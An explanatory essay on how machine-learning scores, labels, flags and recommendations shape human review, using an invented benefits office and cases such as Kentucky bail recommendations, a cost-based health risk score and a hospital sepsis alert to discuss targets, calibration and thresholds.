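# Predictions, classifications and recommendations from machine-learning systems, and when human review of them is meaningful

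## What a model outputs and what a decision adds

A machine-learning system finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to estimate something unknown about a new one. Banks use such systems to estimate whether a borrower will default, hospitals to look for disease on a scan, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing. In many of these settings, a person makes the final decision or at least has to look at the output before it takes effect. This step is called human review. The reviewer has the formal power to change the outcome, and lawmakers and managers count on reviewers to catch the cases the system gets wrong. The same estimate can be shown to the reviewer as a number, a label, a warning or an instruction.

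An invented benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month. Of these, 200 are irregular, meaning that they involve undeclared income, duplication or an honest mistake on the form. A model estimates the probability that each claim is irregular, and officers review some of the claims before payments stop. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, which introduces the EU's law on AI, gives public benefit applications as one example of a setting where it may be hard to tell whether a system has unfairly disadvantaged someone.

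### One claim, five outputs

One of the claims gets a probability of 0.30. This is a prediction, an estimate of something unknown about a case, and it already leaves out a lot of detail. The claim could have got 0.30 because the claimant moved house twice this year or because the employer's payroll record differs from the form by a small sum, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

The office can turn the number into a category, which is called classification. For example, it might label every claim above a threshold of 0.20 "high risk". Claims at 0.21 and 0.95 then look alike, because the label does not show how far each is above the threshold. The label also adds a judgement, since somebody had to decide that "high" begins at 0.20. Few people who see "high risk" on a claim at 0.21 would guess that the claim is more likely to be in order than not.

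A flag marks a case as needing attention without naming an action. A red mark beside the claim does not include even a label, so the officer learns neither how likely an irregularity is nor what to do about it. The mark adds the judgement that this file is worth twenty minutes of the office's time and the unmarked ones are not.

A ranking might place the same claim 140th out of 10,000. The ranking shows how claims compare but omits their probabilities. In a month with few high-probability claims, the 140th claim might have a probability of 0.05, and its rank would not show this. Rankings suit an office that can check only a fixed number of files, but they make a claimant's chance of a check depend on who else applied that month.

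The last kind of output is a recommendation, which names the action to take, such as "stop payment". It leaves out the probability and the other things the office could do, such as phoning the claimant, asking for a payslip, or paying now and auditing later. It also adds somebody's view of how bad each possible mistake would be. Anyone who has the probability can work out the recommendation once they decide how bad each mistake would be, but nobody can recover the original 0.30 from "stop payment".

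### Why a prediction does not settle the decision

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a recommendation as a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and many different recommendations can fit the same prediction. In Kentucky, for example, judges already had access to a prediction of whether a defendant would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not require defendants with low or moderate predicted risk to post money for release. The risk calculation stayed the same, but the recommendation affected judges' decisions. The state could have limited the recommendation to low-risk defendants without changing any prediction.

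The benefits office can make two mistakes. If it stops a payment that was in order, a family may miss the rent. If it pays an irregular claim, it loses money that it may not recover. If the estimate of 0.30 is accurate, about 70 of every 100 stops on claims like this one would hit people who were entitled to their money. An office that considers a wrongful stop much worse will keep paying, and perhaps ask for a payslip. An office that can restore a payment within a day but can never recover an overpayment might stop it. The two offices agree about the facts but weigh the mistakes differently, and the ratio of those weights determines the probability at which stopping becomes the better choice.

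Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive systems. A descriptive system might classify a mole as potentially cancerous and leave the doctor and patient to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. A prescriptive system makes that choice, which presupposes an aim, a set of acceptable means and a way of weighing side effects. A person who follows its advice without having seen and endorsed that weighing makes a decision that is only partly their own. Sometimes there is no explicit weighing. Zeiser discusses a system that predicts which breast cancer treatment other physicians would have chosen, and doctors can read its probabilities as recommendation scores. A benefits office could similarly train a model on its officers' past decisions. The output "stop payment" would then mean roughly that officers there have usually stopped similar claims,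 and it would reproduce their bad habits too.

Zeiser argues that an office cannot keep values out of the machine by showing only descriptions, because people have already chosen what to measure and which data to collect. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe by the law professor Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), gives the example of a company that wants software to find good employees and must first decide whether "good" means selling the most or never arriving late. In the benefits office, counting honest mistakes as irregular is a similar choice, and it changes which claims get 0.30. The objection is sound, but an officer who sees 0.30 can still weigh the consequences of stopping the payment, while one who sees "stop payment" must first undo someone else's weighing of them, usually without knowing what it was.

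### Errors, base rates and calibration

Suppose 400 of the month's claims score above the 0.20 threshold, the office flags them all, and 120 turn out to be irregular.

| | Irregular | In order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 280 (false positives) | 400 |
| Not flagged | 80 (false negatives) | 9,520 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a case wrongly passed. The 280 false positives can be reported accurately in two ways. The system flags 2.9% of the claims that are in order (280 of 9,800), and 70% of its flags are wrong (280 of 400). These percentages differ so much because the base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing predicted is true, is only 2% here. Claims in order outnumber irregular ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the irregular claims do.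 A reviewer who has heard only the 2.9% figure will expect most flags to be right.

A low base rate also makes overall accuracy a nearly useless measure. This system gets 9,640 of the 10,000 claims right, or 96.4%, but a system that never flagged anything would get 98% right while finding no irregular claims.

The estimate of 70 wrongful stops in 100 assumed that the model is calibrated, meaning that when it gives cases a probability of 30%, the prediction turns out true for about 30% of them. The office can test this by investigating a batch of claims with scores near 0.30 and counting how often the prediction was true. If the share is only 10%, anyone weighing costs against the score will stop far too many payments. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave every claim a probability of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated in this office but would not distinguish between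 claims. Ranking claims does not require calibration, because the order may be right even when every probability is twice as high as it should be.

### Stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, reasoning that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the benefits office, software gathers information when it fetches payroll records. The 0.30 is part of the analysis, "stop payment" is the choice of action, and a program that halts the bank transfer carries it out. An office may automate one stage heavily and leave the next to its staff.

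In *Automation*, a textbook chapter on the model, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) distinguish the second stage from the third as Albright does, on the grounds that a system that selects an action must make assumptions, stated or hidden, about costs and values. They also set out the model's ten-level scale of how much the machine takes over. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out an action if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

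The model works better as a vocabulary than as a theory of behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher's comments on the evidence, agreed that models of this family may not describe what operators of complex systems do. An inspector who knows that an office works at level 5 knows who has to press the button, but not how carefully anyone reads the file first.

### In, on and out of the loop

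Today, people more often describe human involvement in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must act before an output takes effect. A person on the loop watches and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, the output takes effect and nobody can stop it. People use these phrases loosely. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition of a human in the loop as human input "at some level", and dismisses it as too vague to mean much.

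Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is a switch, able to redirect the process but not needed for it to run, and is on the loop. In the benefits office, the officer is a gate if a payment stops only after they sign, and a switch if it stops on Friday evening unless they cancel. The difference is a single step on the older scale, from level 5 to level 6, but when the officer is ill or has 300 other files to read, the claimant keeps the money for now with a gate and loses it with a switch.

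There is less agreement on what to call people who review decisions only afterwards. An officer who audits last week's stopped payments can change how the system treats future claims but is too late to prevent those stops. Baum and Laux count this as a delayed form of being on the loop, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. The important difference for the claimant is whether anyone can act before the payment stops.

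The phrase also covers several jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the person must prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, the person must authorise a grave action; and in machine learning, the person's responses help to train the model. An officer who approves stops may be doing all three jobs at once, and the jobs can interfere with each other. If the officer nearly always agrees with the model, the approvals are poor training data because they mostly repeat the model's own estimates.

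Under Baum and Laux's definition, an officer whose signature is required is in the loop even if signing has become routine, and they accept this consequence. They treat how the officer thinks as a separate matter. Of two officers with the same power to stop a payment, one may form their own view of the claim while the other lets the system's output shape theirs, and only the first gives the office an independent check.

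### How lawmakers define AI by its outputs

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by what it produces, "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each term. Under the guidelines, a prediction estimates an unknown value from known ones, and content is new material such as text or images. Recommendations suggest specific actions, products or services, and they become decisions if the system applies them automatically. A decision involves no human intervention. The guidelines do not bind the courts. They also exclude some simple prediction systems from the definition, so an office whose score comes from a very basic statistical rule would have to check whether the Act applies.

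*The Rules of the City of New York* takes a similar approach to software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Its rules for this software, in force since May 2023, apply to tools that issue a "simplified output", meaning a prediction or classification, which may be a score, a tag or category, a recommendation or a ranking. This definition treats a recommendation as a form of prediction and leaves out the judgement about costs. Whether a tool is covered also depends on how the employer uses the output. The rules apply if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's own judgement.

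The two approaches give different results when an officer approves every recommendation without reading the file. Under the Commission's wording, the output still seems to be a recommendation, because a person applied it. New York's first condition, if extended from hiring to benefits, would cover this case, because the decision was based only on the output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision becomes equivalent to an automated one when the operator accepts the output mainly because an automated system produced it. It defines oversight as meaningful when the person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions.

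The opposite of meaningful review is a rubber stamp, a review that exists formally but does not change outcomes when the output is wrong. In 2018, Zuiderveen Borgesius relayed warnings about such reviews, on the ground that reviewers often lack the time, context or skills to decide well. The benefits office can have an officer sign every decision to stop a payment and still not know how showing "stop payment" instead of 0.30 affects the officer's decision, or what would make the review meaningful.

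## Choosing what to predict and where to set the threshold

Someone has to choose what a score will estimate, which developers call the target, before anyone decides how to show the score to an officer. The target has to be something that past records contain. The benefits office wants to know whether stopping a payment would be right, but its records hold something narrower, such as whether an officer once marked a claim irregular. A model that predicts its target accurately can still mislead the people who use it if the target is a poor proxy for what the office cares about, if it describes what happens under present practice when the office needs to know what its action would change, or if it exists only for the people whom earlier decisions let through.

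### When the target is a proxy

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure. In one well-documented case, US health systems use a commercial risk score to help choose which patients with complex needs get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital, along with their diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The developer had trained the model behind the score to predict each patient's total medical costs.

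Costs and illness usually rise together, because sicker patients get more care. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for White patients, probably partly because Black patients face barriers to getting care and have poorer relations with doctors. A model that predicts costs well will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. At the score where the programme selected patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

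The score was nevertheless well calibrated for costs, so anyone who tested the model against that target would have found little wrong with it. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same kind of data with different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when the target was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the model trained on cost. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reached a similar result with a different statistical measure. High-risk Black and White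 patients differed markedly when the target was cost, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the target was chronic conditions.

The developer had reasons for predicting costs. The programme was partly meant to save money, insurance claims are detailed and easy to obtain, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to compare ten widely used models. Illness has no single agreed measure, and counting chronic conditions gives a mild one the same weight as a severe one.

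Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, collected similar substitutions from other fields, including these:

| What the decision-maker wants to know | What the model predicts | What the prediction is for |
|---|---|---|
| Medical need | Health care costs | Offering extra care |
| Danger to a child | Placement in foster care, or several referrals within two years | Investigating a family |
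| Risk of suicide | Whether someone assessed the person as being at high risk | Requesting a welfare check |
| Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Releasing a defendant or setting bail |

In the second and third rows, the target is largely a record of what people decided or reported. If neighbours and teachers report poor families more readily, a model will correctly predict more referrals for poor families. The benefits office has the same problem, because "irregular" in its records means that an officer judged the case irregular.

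### Risk under present care

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

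Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. The model correctly estimated their risk under this existing care. But a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk if the patient goes home, and asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous without hospital care.

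The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which were hard to interpret. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC here is the probability that a model gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team still rejected the neural networks because, although it knew several ways to correct the asthma error, it could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. With logistic regression, someone could change the weight on asthma by hand.

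Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and they suspected the cause was the same. The readable model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of random forests, a less readable method, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these data.

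Deleting the asthma term removes one visible error, but a doctor still cannot learn from the model how risky it would be to send the patient home. That requires a model that estimates the outcome under each possible action. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) does this for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In one worked example, the estimated cardiovascular risk at a follow-up visit is 17.72% without treatment and 13.28% if statins have had their expected effect on the patient's risk factors.

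Such estimates depend on assumptions about how the action works. If the statins have not improved the patient's risk factors, the main model's estimate is still 17.72%, while a version that assumes the drug also protects people directly gives 16.59%. Records of past patients may not show which assumption is right. The benefits office would have similar trouble estimating what happens if it stops a payment, phones the claimant first, or pays and audits later. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) nevertheless argues for designing decision systems around interventions, because treating prediction as an isolated task ignores how the system changes what people do.

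### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A bank learns whether a borrower will repay only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant will return only if it releases them. A benefits office finds an irregularity only if somebody investigates the claim.

Suppose that for years officers have mainly checked people who recently moved house, and each month they find 100 of the 200 irregular claims. The other 100 are recorded as correct. A model trained on these records will give recent movers high scores and may give very low scores to people with undeclared income who have lived at one address for a decade. If the office tests the model on newer records produced by the same pattern of checks, the scores may look well calibrated. Officers then check even more movers, and the next model is trained on even less information about everyone else.

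Earlier decisions can distort a model's inputs too. In the pneumonia data, a zero for blood urea nitrogen often meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The readable model treated the missing test as a sign of lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order it for patients who look healthy. A missing test therefore helps predict risk while doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. If staff on a busy ward stop ordering it for sick patients, the same zero will make those patients look safer than they are.

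The usual remedy is to collect some outcomes regardless of the score. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care at random for this purpose. A benefits office can do this more easily, by asking randomly chosen claimants for a payslip without stopping anyone's payment. Finding enough irregular claims would still take time. At a base rate of 2%, 300 random checks a month would find about six, or 72 in a year.

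### Accurate predictions that do harm

A prediction can also change the outcome it forecasts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example in which a medical centre treats end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy. The centre wants to treat fewer people because the therapy has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom the therapy would have helped.

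As an invented example, suppose the centre has been treating 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. After six months, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group are alive. The therapy makes no difference to survival in the slow group, but without it only 20 of the fast group would live that long. The model correctly predicts survival of 60% and 40%, and the centre stops treating the fast group. Twenty more patients die within six months, while the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A manager who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

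Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after people start using it, and harmful if some group's outcomes get worse. They prove that a model can be both. They also prove that if a model was calibrated on past data and remains calibrated in use, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the model loses calibration because 20% of patients with a predicted survival of 40% now survive. But it would also lose calibration if the centre had started treating a neglected group and saved 20 lives, so the loss doesn't by itself show whether the model did harm.

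A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that is helping patients. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one. The model will then be worse at separating patients who have heart attacks from those who don't, because the treatment worked.

The proofs assume that doctors previously treated everyone or nobody and that the model adds a single yes-or-no feature. Conditions in most hospitals are much less simple, but the accompanying simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling models even without extreme treatment effects. In the paper's 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommended a trial that gives a random subset of caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They also found that US and European regulators'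 guidance on monitoring medical AI focused on predictive performance, which would not reveal the problem.

A benefits office could also make its own predictions come true. A claimant whose payment stops may lose their flat, move in with relatives and submit a form that no longer matches the office's records. The next claim is then irregular, and the earlier score seems justified. Wang and colleagues give a similar example from the courts, where setting higher bail because of a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending can increase that risk.

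### What a reviewer cannot see in one file

In the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors received information from the records of patients above the 55th percentile of the score and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not significantly different. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. The review corrected only a small part of the error. Administrative factors that the researchers could not observe also affected enrolment, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' judgement.

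A doctor who opens the file of a Black patient with four chronic conditions and a moderately high score sees nothing odd. The fault appears only when someone compares many patients with the same score and finds that one group is sicker. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, similarly notes that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge calibration across a population.

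The other faults are hidden for different reasons. A patient's file records what happened under the care they received, but not what would have happened under the alternative. If a prediction is self-fulfilling, the follow-up seems to confirm it. Nobody opens the files of people the model wrongly scores as safe, unless the office sends some of them for review anyway.

A knowledgeable reviewer may catch an occasional glaring error. Most doctors would question a low pneumonia risk for someone with severe asthma, but would be less likely to question it for someone with a history of chest pain. Researchers on the pneumonia project noticed the asthma error by reading the model's rules. An office should therefore have someone compare outcomes across groups and examine the target before deployment, because officers reviewing claims later will not be able to do either.

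### The case against predicting at all

Because of problems like these, Wang and colleagues would treat any system for "predictive optimization" as illegitimate by default until its developer explains how it avoids seven recurring flaws. Their term covers systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about those people based on the predictions. They compiled 47 examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight influential ones in detail. The seven flaws are poor proxies, interventions that change outcomes, training data from a different population, limits on how well anyone can predict social outcomes, unequal performance between groups, a lack of ways to contest decisions, and incentives to game the system. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but Wang and colleagues argue in the version published in 2024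 that the approach fails "on its own terms".

One reply is that without a score, the health programme would still have had to choose patients somehow, and that method would have had flaws too. A model with a better target selected more of the sickest Black patients than the existing combination of model and doctors did. This also suggests that developers can sometimes repair a bad proxy by changing the target, but the evidence is limited. Sánchez notes that the largest improvement Obermeyer and colleagues report, from 17.7% to 46.5% Black patients among those selected automatically, comes from a simulation rather than a programme that changed its practice.

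Another reply is that the critique is about predicting the future, whereas the benefits office estimates something that is already true or false, which an officer can check by asking for a payslip. The limits on forecasting people's lives therefore matter less here than in bail or hiring, but the objections about proxies, unequal errors and contesting decisions still apply in full. In either setting, it seems reasonable to ask the developer to justify the target, provided the office also asks how good its decisions are without the model.

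### Turning costs into a threshold

Even with a target it can defend and a calibrated model, the office still has to decide how probable an irregularity must be before it stops a claim. Let p be the probability that a claim is irregular, C_FP the cost of a false positive (stopping a legitimate claim), and C_FN the cost of a false negative (paying an irregular one). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

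If the office stops the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it pays, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

To set the threshold, the office has to decide how many unrecovered overpayments would be as bad as one missed rent payment. It doesn't have to put a price in euros on the missed payment, because the threshold depends only on how bad the two outcomes are relative to each other.

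If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful stop, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10, and the office should stop the payment on the earlier claim at 0.30. The expected loss, counted in wrongful stops, is 0.7 for stopping and 2.7 for paying. If a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80, and the office should pay the same claim. The expected loss, counted in misses, is then 2.8 for stopping and 0.3 for paying. An officer who sees only a coarse band such as "medium risk" cannot apply either threshold.

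The base rate does not appear in the formula because a calibrated probability already accounts for it. An office should not lower its threshold just because irregular claims are rare.

The assumption that correct decisions cost nothing is often false, especially when the action is a check. Suppose a check takes an officer twenty minutes and costs €15, an irregular claim would lose the office €600, and the officer always finds the truth. If p is the probability that a claim is irregular, checking is worthwhile when p × 600 exceeds 15, which means when p is above 0.025. The claim at 0.30 is therefore worth checking, even in an office that would not stop a payment below 0.80. An office that uses the same threshold to flag claims and to stop payments will probably set it badly for at least one of those decisions.

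The same error can also harm some people more than others. Losing benefits for a week may lead to eviction for a claimant without savings but only inconvenience a claimant who has them. A single threshold is based on the average harm, which is a reason to let officers depart from it when they know more about the claimant.

### Two thresholds in the benefits office

Suppose the office is choosing between two thresholds. At the lower one, the model catches 80% of the 200 irregular claims and flags 5% of the 9,800 that are in order. At the higher one, it catches 50% and flags 1%. The last two rows of the table assume that the office stops every flagged payment, and give the total cost of mistakes under the two ratios used above.

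| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | No flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims caught | 160 | 100 | 0 |
| Claims in order but flagged | 490 | 98 | 0 |
| Total flags | 650 | 198 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 51% | – |
| Irregular claims missed | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Cost if a miss is nine times as bad, in wrongful stops | 850 | 998 | 1,800 |
| Cost if a wrongful stop is four times as bad, in misses | 2,000 | 492 | 200 |

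If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful stop, the lower threshold is better, even though three quarters of its flags are wrong. If a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a miss, the higher threshold is better than the lower one, but stopping no payments is better than using either. This is because the office should then be at least 80% sure before it acts, and only about half of the higher threshold's flags are right. The office might find some claims scoring above 0.80 that are worth stopping, or it could use the flags only to decide which claimants to phone.

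The additional flags are also less accurate than the 25% figure suggests. Lowering the threshold adds 452 flags, of which 60 are right, or about 13%. Each additional irregular claim found therefore comes with about 6.5 additional false positives. An office that stays at the higher threshold is acting as though a miss were less than 6.5 times as bad as a wrongful stop. This is true even if nobody there has compared the two, or if the office chose the threshold because it has enough staff for 200 checks.

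Reviewing 650 flags at twenty minutes each would take about 217 hours a month, and reviewing 198 would take 66. The figures for irregular claims caught also depend on officers recognising every correct flag, and the office has to measure whether they still do when most flags are wrong.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The cost rule works only if the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Suppose every score near the threshold is twice as high as it should be. An office that has chosen a threshold of 0.10 will then stop payments at a true probability of 0.05, where stopping has an expected cost of 0.95 wrongful stops and paying has an expected cost of only 0.45. Testing only how well the system ranks cases would not reveal the problem.

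Scores can also be too cautious, meaning too close to the middle of the range. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) used a model that judged whether images of white blood cells showed possible signs of cancer, and it was right about 94% of the time. Its probabilities were less certain than this accuracy warranted because it had learned from human probability judgements. When scores are too cautious, too many cases cross a low threshold and too few cross a high one. A case with a true probability of 0.03 might get a score of 0.12 and cross a threshold of 0.10, while a case with a true probability of 0.90 might get 0.75 and fall short of a threshold of 0.80.

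A calibrated model can lose its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose the benefits office improves its form and irregular claims fall from 200 a month to 20. If the lower threshold still catches 80% of them and flags 5% of the other claims, it produces 16 correct flags and 499 false ones. Irregular claims have fallen by 90%, but officers still have 515 flags a month to review, down from 650, and only 3% of them are correct.

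The individual scores need correcting as well. If irregular claims have become rarer but otherwise look the same, the office can multiply each score's odds (the probability that the claim is irregular divided by the probability that it is in order) by the same factor by which the base rate's odds have changed. A score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of about 0.43. The base rate's odds have fallen to roughly a tenth of what they were, so the claim's odds fall to about 0.042, which corresponds to a probability of 0.04. With a threshold of 0.10, the office would have stopped this claim last year but should now let it through.

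Wang and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, a tool courts use when making decisions about defendants awaiting trial. It draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions, but in some places that use it, the base rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data. Its risk thresholds are therefore badly miscalibrated there, and courts detain too many people.

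### A sepsis alert in hospitals

In 2017 Epic, a large US maker of medical-records software, released a model that warned hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the tool. According to Sánchez's summary, an outside validation in 2021 covered 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63. The alerts caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of alerts were right.

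In the validation, the model also gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis. Together, these figures imply that about 65 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model would catch about 21 of these and miss 44, while raising about 159 false alarms. Seven or eight false alarms for each correct one may be acceptable when a check is quick and a missed case can kill. Missing two thirds of the cases is much harder to defend. A hospital could catch more cases by lowering the threshold, but with an AUC of 0.63 it would have to accept many more false alarms.

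Part of the disagreement was about the target, because the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the validation team accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered the billing codes Epic had relied on imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Billing data again stood in for illness, as it had in the health programme that predicted costs.

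Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise another possibility in their preprint. If staff responded to alerts and prevented some cases of sepsis, the model would look worse because those cases would not count as correct predictions. But this would explain much of the result only if the alerts had prevented a lot of sepsis. For the model to have caught half of all cases had its alerts prompted no treatment, the alerts must have prevented about as many cases as the model was recorded as catching. Only a comparison of patients with and without the alerts could rule this out.

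According to Wang and colleagues, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version after the validation and a series of news reports. In 2026, the company told the journalist Vaidya that its current model can be adapted to each hospital and that an independent study had validated it at four health systems. That study appears to be the one by Wong and colleagues, who tested a new sepsis model prospectively at four major US health systems. The new model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it better than the earlier model did, but its performance varied a lot between institutions, and it produced many alerts, few of which were correct. A hospital that adopts the newer model still needs to measure its performance on its own patients before choosing a threshold, since results from another hospital may be a poor guide.

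### Who should own the threshold

Whoever configures the software often chooses the threshold. A vendor knows the model but usually does not know a particular office's base rate or how a wrongful stop affects its claimants. A data scientist may choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. That choice involves a value judgement, because minimising total errors treats both kinds as equally bad, and the rule then gives a threshold of 0.50. In the benefits office, it means treating a family's missed rent as exactly as bad as an overpayment.

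Officers know more about individual claimants, but if each officer set their own threshold, two people with identical claims could be treated differently depending on which officer handled them. Officers also see too few outcomes to know how often claims at a given score prove irregular. They are better placed to explain why a particular claimant should be an exception than to set the threshold for 10,000 claimants.

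Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that much of the power in such systems is exercised before any individual decision is made. Need is represented by a predicted cost and opportunity by an eligibility threshold, and both choices involve value judgements. Ji also criticises work on human oversight for focusing more on the professional who uses the system than on the person affected by the decision. Even a thoughtful manager can choose a threshold in a way that leaves out the people harmed by a wrongful stop.

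In a public benefits office, the official who answers publicly for its decisions is probably the best person to decide how to weigh wrongly stopped benefits against missed irregular claims, within any limits lawmakers set and after hearing from claimants' representatives. That official should state the ratio in writing, for example that one wrongful stop counts as much as four missed irregular claims, and explain why. Specialists can then convert the ratio into a threshold and report how many people it will affect. Publishing the ratio should not help anyone cheat, because it does not reveal what raises or lowers a score.

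The same person should have to approve changes to the target or the model, because a software update that raises scores slightly can stop hundreds more payments even if the threshold stays at 0.80.

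## Choosing how the output is shown: score, category, flag or recommendation

Once an office has a calibrated score and a threshold, it has to decide what its officers will see. People respond differently to the number 0.30, the label "high risk", a red flag and the words "stop payment", even when all four come from the same model.

Officers may not need the exact number. In one experiment, covered in the next section, a three-level signal did nearly as well as a full probability. There is more evidence on what happens when the output names an action.

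### A recommendation added to an existing prediction

Most institutions introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed decisions. Kentucky's courts introduced them separately, and Albright used about 131,000 bail cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to measure the effect of adding the recommendation.

Court staff scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points on a checklist that mostly covered criminal history. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. Within a day of booking, a court officer described the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the points. From 8 June 2011, state law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could depart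 from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The state recommended lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up about 90% of the total, but judges had previously granted it in only 32% of cases. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, instead of below 14.

Albright measured the effect in two ways. One, difference-in-differences, compares the change in decisions for cases that got a recommendation with the change for high-risk cases that did not. It assumes that without the recommendations, both groups would have followed the same trend. Lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk ones, an increase of about 50% from the starting rate of 31%.

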